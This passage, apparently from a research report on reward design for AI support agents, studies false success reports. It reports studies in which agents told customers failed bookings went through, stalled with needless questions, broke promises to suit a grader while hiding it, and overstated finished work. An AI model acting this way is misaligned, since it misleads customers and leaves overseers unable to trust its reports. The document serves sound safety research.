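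The calculation above doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Neither does Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes. With the division, the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the earlier example where honest reports received a reward of 0. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the earlier formula for rewards of 0 and 1, and the formula holds for any two values because the division cancels the gap between them. With the division, raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.9 would therefore not change the push towards false claims in this group.

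Penalties lose force in the same way. If only one attempt in eight makes a false claim, that attempt's advantage is +2.65 if the claim goes uncaught and −2.65 if it is caught, whatever the values of *h* and *c* (as long as *h* lies between −*c* and 1). Training then discourages the claim on average only if *q* exceeds 0.5. The formula gave 0.2 for *h* = 0.2 and *c* = 3, so a team that relied on it while using standard GRPO could reward rare false claims without realising it. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the break-even formula valid.

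### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

A satisfaction rating can produce the same result as a closure reward if the customer gives it too early. In the same group of eight, the reward is now the number of stars divided by five. If the survey arrives an hour after the conversation, the two customers who expect a refund give five stars and the six who heard bad news give two. If it arrives after the refund was due, the two customers who received nothing give one star, and the other six, whose tickets went to a human who paid them, give four. The ratings are invented, and the advantages again omit the division.

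| When the customer rates | Reward for a false claim | Reward for an admission | Advantage of a false claim | Advantage of an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an hour | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| After the refund was due | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.45 | +0.15 |

The agent behaves the same way in both rows. In the first row, *q* is zero because the customer cannot check the work, so an honest report would earn as much reward as a false one only if customers liked bad news as much as good news. *RLHS* (2025) tested a version of the later survey, in which evaluators saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Compared with immediate feedback, this made the model's advice more useful in three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, while satisfaction stayed high.

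*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the underlying problem theoretically for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare attempts and a training system infers a reward from their choices. The evaluator sees part of each attempt, forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt seems better. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best policy.

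Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both measured against the policy that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the trained policy's work by more, and the policy looks better overall. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates its work by less, but the policy achieves less, for instance because it spends effort on proving what it did. They prove that the trained policy must show at least one of these faults if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, the policy that looks best is not actually best, and the policy that is actually best does not look best.

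One of their examples is close to the failed refund. An agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. A failed installation is worth −5, but the agent can suppress error messages, and the log then looks as though the agent had stopped after the driver. Let *u* be the evaluator's suspicion that such a silent log hides a failure, and *d* the extra penalty the evaluator would attach to hiding one. Apart from the credit for the driver, which is the same either way, a visible failure looks like −5 and a silent log looks like −*u*(5 + *d*). Hiding the error therefore pays when

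$$u < \frac{5}{5+d}$$

If *d* is 5, hiding a failure brings the agent a higher reward unless the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not. In a small simulation with an artificial evaluator, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted.

Suspicion works much like the detection chance *q*, but it also penalises honest agents. Suppose CUDA is unlikely to install and the best choice is to stop after the driver. Stopping there also leaves a silent log. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, training favours attempting the installation with errors visible, because even a visible failure looks better than silence. Similarly, telling a support team's reviewers to distrust short reports could produce longer reports and needless work, when the reviewers need access to the payment record.

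Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the system, and they explicitly exclude agents that tell people how the work went. In customer support, the agent's message is nearly all the customer has to go on, so the theorem does not strictly cover the kettle ticket, although the same incentive applies. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which the evaluator's view can also depend on the agent's actions. This definition is the better starting point for a theory of support agents because messages can count as actions.

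### Testing the break-even point in training

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested whether a break-even calculation made before training predicts how training ends. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can verify, or it can answer "correct", which earns the reward without any check.

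The unchecked answer pays *b*. A verified counterexample pays *r*, and the model's counterexamples pass the check with probability *p*. On a buggy function, the false answer "correct" always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

This is the earlier comparison with *b* replacing 1 − *q*(1 + *c*) and *pr* replacing *h*. For one code model, *p* was 0.735 and *b* was 0.3, so *r* had to exceed *b*/*p*, or about 0.41. The same calculation would apply if a support team rewarded an honest failure report only when a program accepted the attached evidence, such as a matching error in the payment log.

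Bottman and Oblomkov ran the test in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code models and one with school mathematics, where the model could answer or say "I don't know". They called a run collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed, but some still ended less honest than they began. At a ratio of 1.25, the first code model flagged 66% of buggy functions before training, none by step 30, and 39% at step 100, when it was still recovering.

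#### The pull from cases where the claim is true

The early fall comes from the correct functions in the training data. On those, "correct" is the right answer and training reinforces it, but the habit spills over to buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ for this pull. Honesty rises at a given step when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here *p̃* is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both answers. In the code task, κ is *s*′*W*₀/*W*₁. *W*₁ measures how unsettled the model's answers are on buggy functions, and *W*₀ measures the same for correct ones. *s*′ measures how far training on correct functions moves the answers on buggy ones, relative to training on the buggy functions themselves. For the first code model, κ started at about 0.9, so honesty would rise from the start only if *pr*/*b* exceeded about 2.1. As the model settles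 on the correct functions, κ shrinks and the threshold returns to 1.

Training probably pushes a support agent towards saying "your refund is on its way" in a similar way, since the statement is true on most tickets and is reinforced on those. Removing those tickets would not solve the problem. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model at 1.25 on buggy functions alone, it flagged 92% of them after ten steps, compared with 26% when trained on the full data. By step 30 it was also calling every correct function buggy. For the same reason, training on infeasible tasks needs to include feasible ones.

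#### Why runs near the threshold are a race

When *pr*/*b* is below 1, training makes false answers more common. But the model also gets better at finding valid evidence, which raises *p*. Honesty recovers if *pr*/*b* rises above 1 while the model still makes enough honest attempts. If those attempts disappear first, the loss of honesty looks permanent.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. Both rewards had the same average at the start, but better evidence did not raise the chance of winning the lottery. On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the check became much less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or lower. In the runs with the check, *p* had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised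 the ratio to about 1.07.

At 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered within 100 steps and the other ended at 35%, though they differed only in their random seed. At 0.80, every run collapsed. A designer should leave a margin above 1 because the random seed can decide the outcome near the threshold. The designer should also measure *p* on the model about to be trained.

In the ten collapsed runs that started from one model, training changed the model's answers far more than its internal information about which claims were true. A probe fitted to that model's activations before training still ranked true claims above false ones in these runs, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

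#### The ceiling

Raising the reward for honesty eventually becomes counterproductive, because the model also becomes more likely to call correct functions "buggy". Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this effect would start to outweigh the opposite one at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 in the code task. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions, about as many as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. In support, the equivalent would be an agent reporting failure, or handing the ticket over, when the refund has gone through.

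The mathematics runs show a similar danger from penalties. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. For a model that was right 70% of the time, the break-even penalty was 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. When the penalty was four times that, the model said "I don't know" on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

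These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and trained them for at most 200 steps. The logic puzzles were synthetic, the code tasks were short functions, and each code setting had only one run. No model called a refund tool or wrote to a customer. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would have lowered the threshold on the easier logic puzzles to *r* = *b*, but they did not train a model that way.

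The comparison with 1 is simple to derive and likely to carry over to other tasks, at least as a first check. The ceiling is much less likely to carry over. It was about 2.2 for code and was estimated at about 4 for the easier logic puzzles, higher than any ratio in the experiments. A support team would have to find its own ceiling by gradually raising the reward for honest failure reports and counting how often the agent reports failure on work that succeeded.

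## Evidence that training on such rewards causes false reports

Bottman and Oblomkov's small models became less honest when the reward favoured false answers, but they solved puzzles and judged short functions rather than dealing with customers. None of the experiments below rewarded an agent for closing support tickets either. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that rewarded an agent for pleasing simulated customers whose bookings had failed. Other researchers rewarded models for earning emoji reactions or human approval, or changed what a model had learned about its grader. One researcher's experience with commercial agents is suggestive but cannot establish a cause.

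Two of the experiments date from 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones. They are evidence that this kind of training can produce false reports, but a poor guide to how often it does so today.

### Bookings that never went through

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a booking tool that always returned an error. Simulated customers asked the model for flights, hotel rooms, restaurant tables or event tickets. One wanted three seats at the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents, and the tool returned a database connection error. Customers could not see the tool's output, so they had to rely on the agent's account of what had happened.

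The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Another copy of the model played the customer and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers trained the agent to write more replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth.

Customers tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent had hardly ever misbehaved on this task before training, but within a few rounds it was telling customers that their bookings had succeeded. It also learned two ways to avoid mentioning the error. Sometimes it asked for more details, as if it had never called the tool. At other times it questioned the plan, asking things like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

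This is good evidence that the ratings caused the false reports, since nothing else in the training favoured them. Problematic behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, so the effect was not specific to Llama. Training on one task could also cause false reports on another. A model that Williams and colleagues had trained only to advise people on risky choices, such as whether to try smoking, consistently told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

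The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations from the training data. They told it that customers could not see the tool calls and that hiding an error counted as deception. The trained agent stopped claiming success but learned to talk customers out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag. Similarly, when the agent wrote out its reasoning before replying, it stopped inventing booking details but still did not mention the error. In both cases, an audit that counted only explicit false claims would have shown an improvement, even though the customers still had no booking and did not know why.

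In a separate task, the model played a therapist, and only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else properly. If a support agent similarly learned which customers rarely check their bank accounts, it could make most of its false reports to them, and an average over all customers would make the problem look small.

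The booking experiment was unrealistic in ways that probably made false claims more likely. In the *Hamilton* example, the error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, and the agent had no colleague to hand the customer to, so it had few honest ways to help. The tool also never worked. With a more reliable tool, the agent could also have earned the best ratings through real bookings, though these would have reinforced the same confident wording. The experiment therefore does not show how quickly false reports would become more common in an agent that usually succeeds.

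### Real users and affectionate goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. Meta AI users could hold down a finger on a reply and add a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand received one. The team trained a reward model on a million labelled replies to predict which would get a heart, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using that prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

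| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

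The experiment shows a live system learning to end conversations because endings were correlated with reward, although more than 97% of replies still contained no "bye". Ending a conversation is not a false completion report, and a support agent that learned to do the same would raise its closure rate without making any false statements. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it would have offered little protection if warm but false messages had also attracted hearts.

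### Human evaluators and a disputed result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. They then paid people to decide whether the models' outputs were correct, with more money for correct decisions. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a computer program. In all three setups, they approved more of the outputs after the models were trained, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, including more of the wrong ones, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

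| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures need a serious caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original study's code and found that it cut the texts off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the texts. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

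Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the setup with general preferences. They supplied the full texts, used a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had not improved. When they used the truncated texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas with the older model it had fallen. The missing text was therefore probably not the only cause of the original pattern. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two setups.

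In a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long document either. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice. The critics have fewer doubts about the programming result. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

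The question-answering results are thus weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers normally give the model the text it has to answer from. They are a little more relevant to support work, where the customer cannot see the payment record and the agent cannot issue a refund while the payment service is down. The programming result is more useful to a reward designer. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. The model then wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Similarly, a grader that checks only whether a refund message includes an amount and a date could accept a message about a refund that was never issued.

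### What a model learns about its grader

Training on a reward may also teach a model to work out what the grader will reward and do that, even on unfamiliar tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in snapshots of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The snapshots came from a reinforcement learning run for capability only, without safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3.

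The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then attempted a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

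The late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of attempts when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that leadership regarded broken commitments as failures, then reasoned that "usually our responses are graded on whether we call done with correct message" and on whether the tests pass. It made the promise, then broke it without telling the user.

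The difference between 87% and 9% comes from a controlled comparison, because the two copies differed only in their documents. The evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to the grader is weaker, because it comes from snapshots of a single run. Later snapshots might just be better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Better absorption should have affected the model's choices in every conflict between preferences. Over four snapshots, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with someone else's, but its choices in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

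The late snapshot had also broken its promise in close to 87% of attempts before it saw any documents. Most of the gap therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This is partly encouraging, because the same model kept its promise far more often after learning that honesty would score well.

An agent can break a promise and then describe truthfully what it did, so breaking a promise is different from making a false report. In a second task, which came closer to testing false reports, the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. The documents again made a large difference to the late snapshot and a small one to the early snapshot. But even this task did not test whether the agent would claim to have done work it had not done.

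Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues applied the coding-style test to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and to a version that another group had trained to cheat for reward. When the documents reversed the grader's preference between two ways of writing a loop, the original model's choices shifted by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. The effect varied greatly between models. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. If rewarding agents for closing tasks has the same effect, an agent that often earns its reward with false closing messages might become more willing to cut corners elsewhere, but none of these experiments trained such an agent.

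### When the reward ignores failure reports

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) complicates the simple account suggested by the evidence so far, that the wrong reward makes a model less honest. The researchers first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit when its attempt at Countdown had failed. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds.

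After training, the 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzle problems, between 34% and 49%, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The average fell from 67.7% before training to 62.8%, with ten models ending above the starting value and ten below. With this much variation, the fall is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

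A program checked every answer, so a false claim of success earned 0, the same as an honest admission. This is the tie in the first row of the earlier break-even table, and chance differences between these runs seem to have determined how often each kind of report appeared. Changing only how the software divided the same calculations into batches, which alters tiny rounding errors, produced admission rates from 0.186 to 0.848. In another test, ten runs continued from the same halfway point with different random samples, and their admission rates ended between 0.112 and 0.880.

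The variation also occurs in behaviours unrelated to admitting failure. Feng and colleagues taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" in some replies, with no rule about when. After training, the share of replies containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 90% across models. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Behaviours that training does not constrain can drift, including honest reports of failure.

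#### Why admissions receive negative credit

Admitting failure is also at a disadvantage within GRPO groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one puzzle. It solves the puzzle in five and reports success. In the three wrong attempts, it admits failure twice and claims success once. Subtracting the average reward of 0.625 gives the following advantages (without division by the standard deviation).

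| What the attempt did | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle and reported success | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | +1.875 |
| Failed and claimed success | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Failed and admitted it | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.25 |

The false claim scores no higher than an admission on the same puzzle. But the advantage applies to every word of an attempt, and an admission appears only in failed attempts, so its total advantage is always negative. Words that report success also appear in correct attempts, so their total is +1.25. To the extent that a model does not distinguish its successes from its failures, training therefore pushes it towards reporting success. The pull that Bottman and Oblomkov measured from correct functions to buggy ones works in much the same way.

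In Feng and colleagues' data, the credit counted against admissions in all 517 groups where the question arose. When they excluded the words of the admission from this credit in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 0.19 on average. The credit therefore influences the admission rate, but it does not explain most of the variation between runs. In follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs, excluding the admissions did not reliably make the runs more alike. Removing all negative credit for failure did not eliminate the variation either, and it made the model worse at the puzzle.

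A closure reward would add to this disadvantage by also rewarding the false claim, so Feng and colleagues' results don't justify using one. But they show that ceasing to reward false claims directly may not be enough to preserve honest failure reports.

Some of the models made false claims even though these earned nothing. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 9% to 28% across the 20 small models, and from 2% to 59% across 19 runs of a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. A team that finds more false reports after training an agent once cannot tell from that run alone whether the reward caused the increase. The same doubt applies in principle to the booking experiment, but drift is a less likely explanation there because the ratings clearly favoured the behaviour and it increased in several models.

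The spread also varies between models. Feng and colleagues found it in a second model family, OLMo, and on a second task, but smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show it to the same degree. The puzzle has no customer to please and involves no tools, so the spread could be much larger or smaller in a support agent.

### Greenblatt's diagnosis of commercial agents

Developers rarely publish the rewards used to train commercial agents, so outsiders have to infer causes from behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, does this from long experience with Anthropic's then recent Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially those that a program could not easily check. In its final report, it often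 listed completed work at length, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted the gaps. Opus 4.6 was better but had the same problem.

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model seeks to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Greenblatt suspects that the pattern comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, together with motivated reasoning. The term does not imply a deliberate plan to deceive, and Greenblatt reports never having seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way".

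The suggested cause is poor rewards on tasks that are hard to grade. A grader can mark an agent down for visibly failing at a difficult part, but may not notice if the agent quietly skips it. This explanation fits the behaviour well, and it also fits an observation about AI reviewers. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent often called it a known limitation or future work, and the reviewer often accepted the excuse.

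But this is one researcher's experience, with no comparison between models trained on different rewards. Greenblatt acknowledges giving agents unusually difficult tasks and letting them run for long periods unsupervised, which makes such failures more common. Other users said that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. Greenblatt also gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, so the account can't replace measurements of newer models.

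### Rival explanations

False reports could also arise without a reward that favours them, and three explanations deserve a test.

#### The agent never saw a failure in training

If an agent could complete every ticket in its training data, a success message such as "your refund is on its way" would always have been the right ending. The agent might then write it after a refund failed, because it had never needed another ending. Some support comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that a model solving a grid puzzle rarely checked its work or reported failure until they added examples of checking to its training. The explanation would also fit the two AppWorld agent designs that Advani excluded because they wrote "success" at the end of every run.

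This explanation cannot account for the booking experiment, though. Every training conversation in that experiment contained a failed booking, and the agent still made more false claims as training went on. Adding tickets that the agent cannot complete, as this explanation would recommend, could therefore backfire under a closure reward, because each of those tickets would give the agent another chance to earn the reward with a false claim.

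#### The agent forgets or misjudges its work

An agent could plausibly forget instructions on a long task. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 usually stopped early near the end of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. But when asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not. This suggests that it already had the information it needed to report accurately, although the question may have prompted it to check its work for the first time.

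An agent is less likely to forget an error during a short task. In the booking experiment, the error was the last thing in the record before the agent replied, as it would be on the kettle ticket. Feng and colleagues tested the role of missing information more directly by interrupting their puzzle model at the point where it might report a failure. Inserting a blank line, which had come before failure reports in its training, made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent than the blank line alone. In that setup, the model seems to have needed a cue to start the report more than evidence of failure. The result depends on the format of the replies, and Feng and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether a model that reported no failure had recognised its error.

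Misjudgment probably still explains some false reports in real support work, as when the refund tool wrongly returns a success message. Rewarding honesty differently would not prevent that kind of false report.

#### The agent copies human text

Language models learn from text written by people, who also tell customers that something is done before it is, but copying alone would not explain why the rate of false reports in the booking experiment rose sharply once the ratings favoured them. Højmark and colleagues used documents that described what graders and company leaders preferred, and vetted them to keep out descriptions of AI models acting on those preferences. The late snapshot therefore had no example in those documents to copy, yet its behaviour changed with the grader's supposed preference.

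Copying probably matters more as a starting point, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Meta's chatbot, for example, said "bye" in 0.72% of its replies before hearts had any weight in its training. Likewise, in Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, a direct reward could bring back honest failure reports only while some still appeared in the model's samples. A team should therefore count both false reports and honest failure reports before it applies any reward.

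#### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate these explanations in support work by training two groups of agents on the same tickets, starting from the same model and so from the same human text. One group would be rewarded for closing a ticket, and the other only when a check of the payment system confirmed the refund. Some tickets would have a broken tool, so that every agent met failures in training. The error message would come just before the final reply, so that forgetting could play little part. If the closure group then made more false reports on the tickets with broken tools, the reward would be the likely cause.

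One run with each reward would not be enough to compare them. Admission rates among Feng and colleagues' small models had a standard deviation of 0.189 between runs. If support agents varied as much, researchers would need about 15 runs per reward for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in the average admission rate, and nearly 60 for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

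## How support workers game closure and satisfaction targets

Human support workers have faced closure targets for decades, and some of them left records. Reward designers can use these records to learn which actions a target encourages, because an AI agent with access to a ticketing system can often take the same actions. The records are less useful for predicting how often a model would take them, since a support worker may hold back out of conscience or fear of dismissal.

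The evidence is uneven. Most accounts of help desks are practitioners' descriptions of what they have seen. The measurements come from one study of an IT company's ticket log, samples of telephone repair records, and data on job-training agencies, which are outside customer support but faced a similar target.

### Closing a ticket before the fix

In the simplest form of gaming, a technician applies a fix that has worked before and marks the ticket resolved without waiting to hear whether it worked this time. Atkinson (2018), in *Schrödinger's Ticket*, says technicians are tempted to do this when managers rate them on how many tickets they resolve in a day or at the first contact. Blake (2016), in *Help Desk Statistics, a Delicate Balance*, recalls technicians at several companies closing tickets too early under pressure to bring the number of open tickets down to zero. Both were writing for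 HDI, a trade body for support staff. Their accounts are good reason to expect early closure under such targets, but neither counted cases, so how common it is remains unclear.

City auditors have found the same practice in 311 services, which many North American cities use to take complaints about problems such as potholes and rubbish. Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023) quotes auditors who found that some city departments closed tickets before completing the work. Staff believed the city judged them on the share of requests closed on time, which the auditors suggested might explain the early closures.

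Sometimes a case is closed before the problem is fixed because of how a department defines "closed", not because a worker is gaming a target. In a 2015 audit, *The Accuracy and Validity of 311 Data Could be Improved*, the City of Kansas City, Missouri, found that each department's managers chose their own definition. Some counted a case as closed once somebody had created a work order, and others only once an inspector had confirmed the repair. A department using the first definition can tell a resident that a case is closed while the pothole is still there, and be following its own rule. Anyone who trains an agent on a closure field should first check whether departments define it differently.

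#### What a reopened ticket can show

Research on Microsoft's bug reports shows why counting reopened tickets is an unreliable way to estimate early closure. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012) analysed reports from two versions of Windows and asked experienced employees why colleagues reopen bugs. Developers recorded each bug's outcome, and the person who had reported the bug usually approved it. The study describes no closure target, so it is closer to a baseline than to a case of gaming.

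Most of the reasons in the 358 replies were innocent. A developer could not reproduce the bug until somebody supplied better instructions, or a bug became more important when more customers ran into it. Some testers reopened bugs because the fix had not yet reached the version they were testing. A few replies described something like early closure, including one about developers who made little effort to reproduce a bug and sent it back to the testers.

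The reopening rate also depended on who had found the bug and who received it. Bugs found by customers were reopened at 1.33 times the overall rate in Windows Vista and 1.12 times in Windows 7. In Vista, a bug first assigned to someone under a different manager from the reporter's was 1.37 times as likely to be reopened as one that the reporters took on themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues could not publish the absolute rates because Microsoft kept them confidential.

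A low reopening rate doesn't prove good work either. In Windows 7, the rate was lowest for bugs reported by first-time reporters and by people whose earlier reports had never led to a fix. The researchers suspect that such people lack the confidence to argue. Customers who have given up on getting help would likewise make a support team's reopening rate look better.

### Pausing and restarting the clock

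The best help-desk data come from a large global IT company whose support team handles requests from its software developers. Gupta, Asadullah and colleagues, in *Reducing User Input Requests to Improve IT Support Ticket Resolution Process*, studied how the team's analysts met their time limits. Each type of ticket has an agreed limit, and the support provider pays a penalty for missing it. The clock pauses whenever an analyst sets the ticket to "awaiting user inputs". This is fair when the analyst needs something from the user, but the analyst can also choose that status without asking for anything.

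In one case, a developer requested software under a nine-hour limit. The analyst first paused the clock to ask for an approval, which the developer took 21 hours and 34 minutes to supply. Later the analyst paused the clock again with the comment "Will check and update soon", and 66 hours after that marked the ticket resolved without having heard from the developer. The clock showed 5 hours and 52 minutes, although the developer had waited 93 hours and 26 minutes.

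To see how common this was, Gupta and colleagues wrote rules to search analysts' comments for typical phrases. They applied the rules to 77,333 requests for user input on 96,756 closed installation tickets.

| What the analyst's comment did | Share of requests | Counted as tactical? |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to act later | 8.1% | Yes |
| Said the work was done and asked the user to check | 5.7% | Yes |
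| Contained no letters or numbers, such as a row of dots | 0.8% | Yes |
| Said that the ticket would go to somebody else | 0.6% | Yes |
| Asked the user to get in touch | 27.3% | No |

The researchers called a request "tactical" if it was made only to pause the clock, not to get information. Tactical requests made up about 15% of the total. Two managers each checked about 100 of the classified comments and agreed with every label.

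The 15% could be too high because it includes requests for users to confirm a fix, which are often good practice. Without those requests, the figure is 9.6%. It could also be too low. The researchers excluded requests to get in touch because the analyst might then have asked for information by phone or chat, but if all of those were tactical too, the figure would be 42.5%. The rules also miss questions whose answers the analyst did not need.

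The researchers also surveyed users, because a log cannot show why an analyst paused the clock. Some of the 95 respondents wrote that analysts paused it while moving a ticket to a colleague. They also described analysts closing tickets without a proper fix to avoid missing the time limit, then reopening them and asking for the same information again. These are only users' accounts, though the users experienced the delays firsthand. Company policy prevented the researchers from asking analysts about unnecessary requests.

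Repeated requests also made some users give up. In the survey, 23% said they had left a ticket unresolved for this reason. Others submitted a new ticket, hoping to get a different analyst. Under a closure reward, the abandoned ticket would count as a success, and the new one might too.

The booking agent that Williams and colleagues trained also learned to stall by asking needless questions. An agent could learn to stall by imitation too, if a company trained it on ticket histories full of comments like "Will check and update soon".

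#### A new ticket with a new deadline

Closing a ticket and opening another restarts the time limit. Dallas's 311 system does this automatically, according to the Dallas City Auditor's *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements* (2026). When a department cannot deal with a request, the system closes it as complete and creates a new one for another department or division, with a new deadline. The resident gets one email about the closure and another about the new request, and neither explains the transfer.

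One resident's request to the sanitation department for a new rubbish cart was transferred four times before the cart arrived. The original deadline was 10 working days and delivery took 20 days, yet the department met all five deadlines along the way. A reward system that treated each transfer as a closure would have given five rewards for the delivery of one cart.

About 5% of requests over the 18 months of the audit involved a transfer, but this figure does not measure gaming. The sanitation department replied that 95.6% of its transfers came from eight types of request that need several steps by design, and managers said that the software makes it hard to correct a request's type without creating a new request. The auditors found that the measure hides delays, but they did not accuse anyone of exploiting it. An AI agent could learn to exploit it during training without intending to.

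### Avoiding hard tickets

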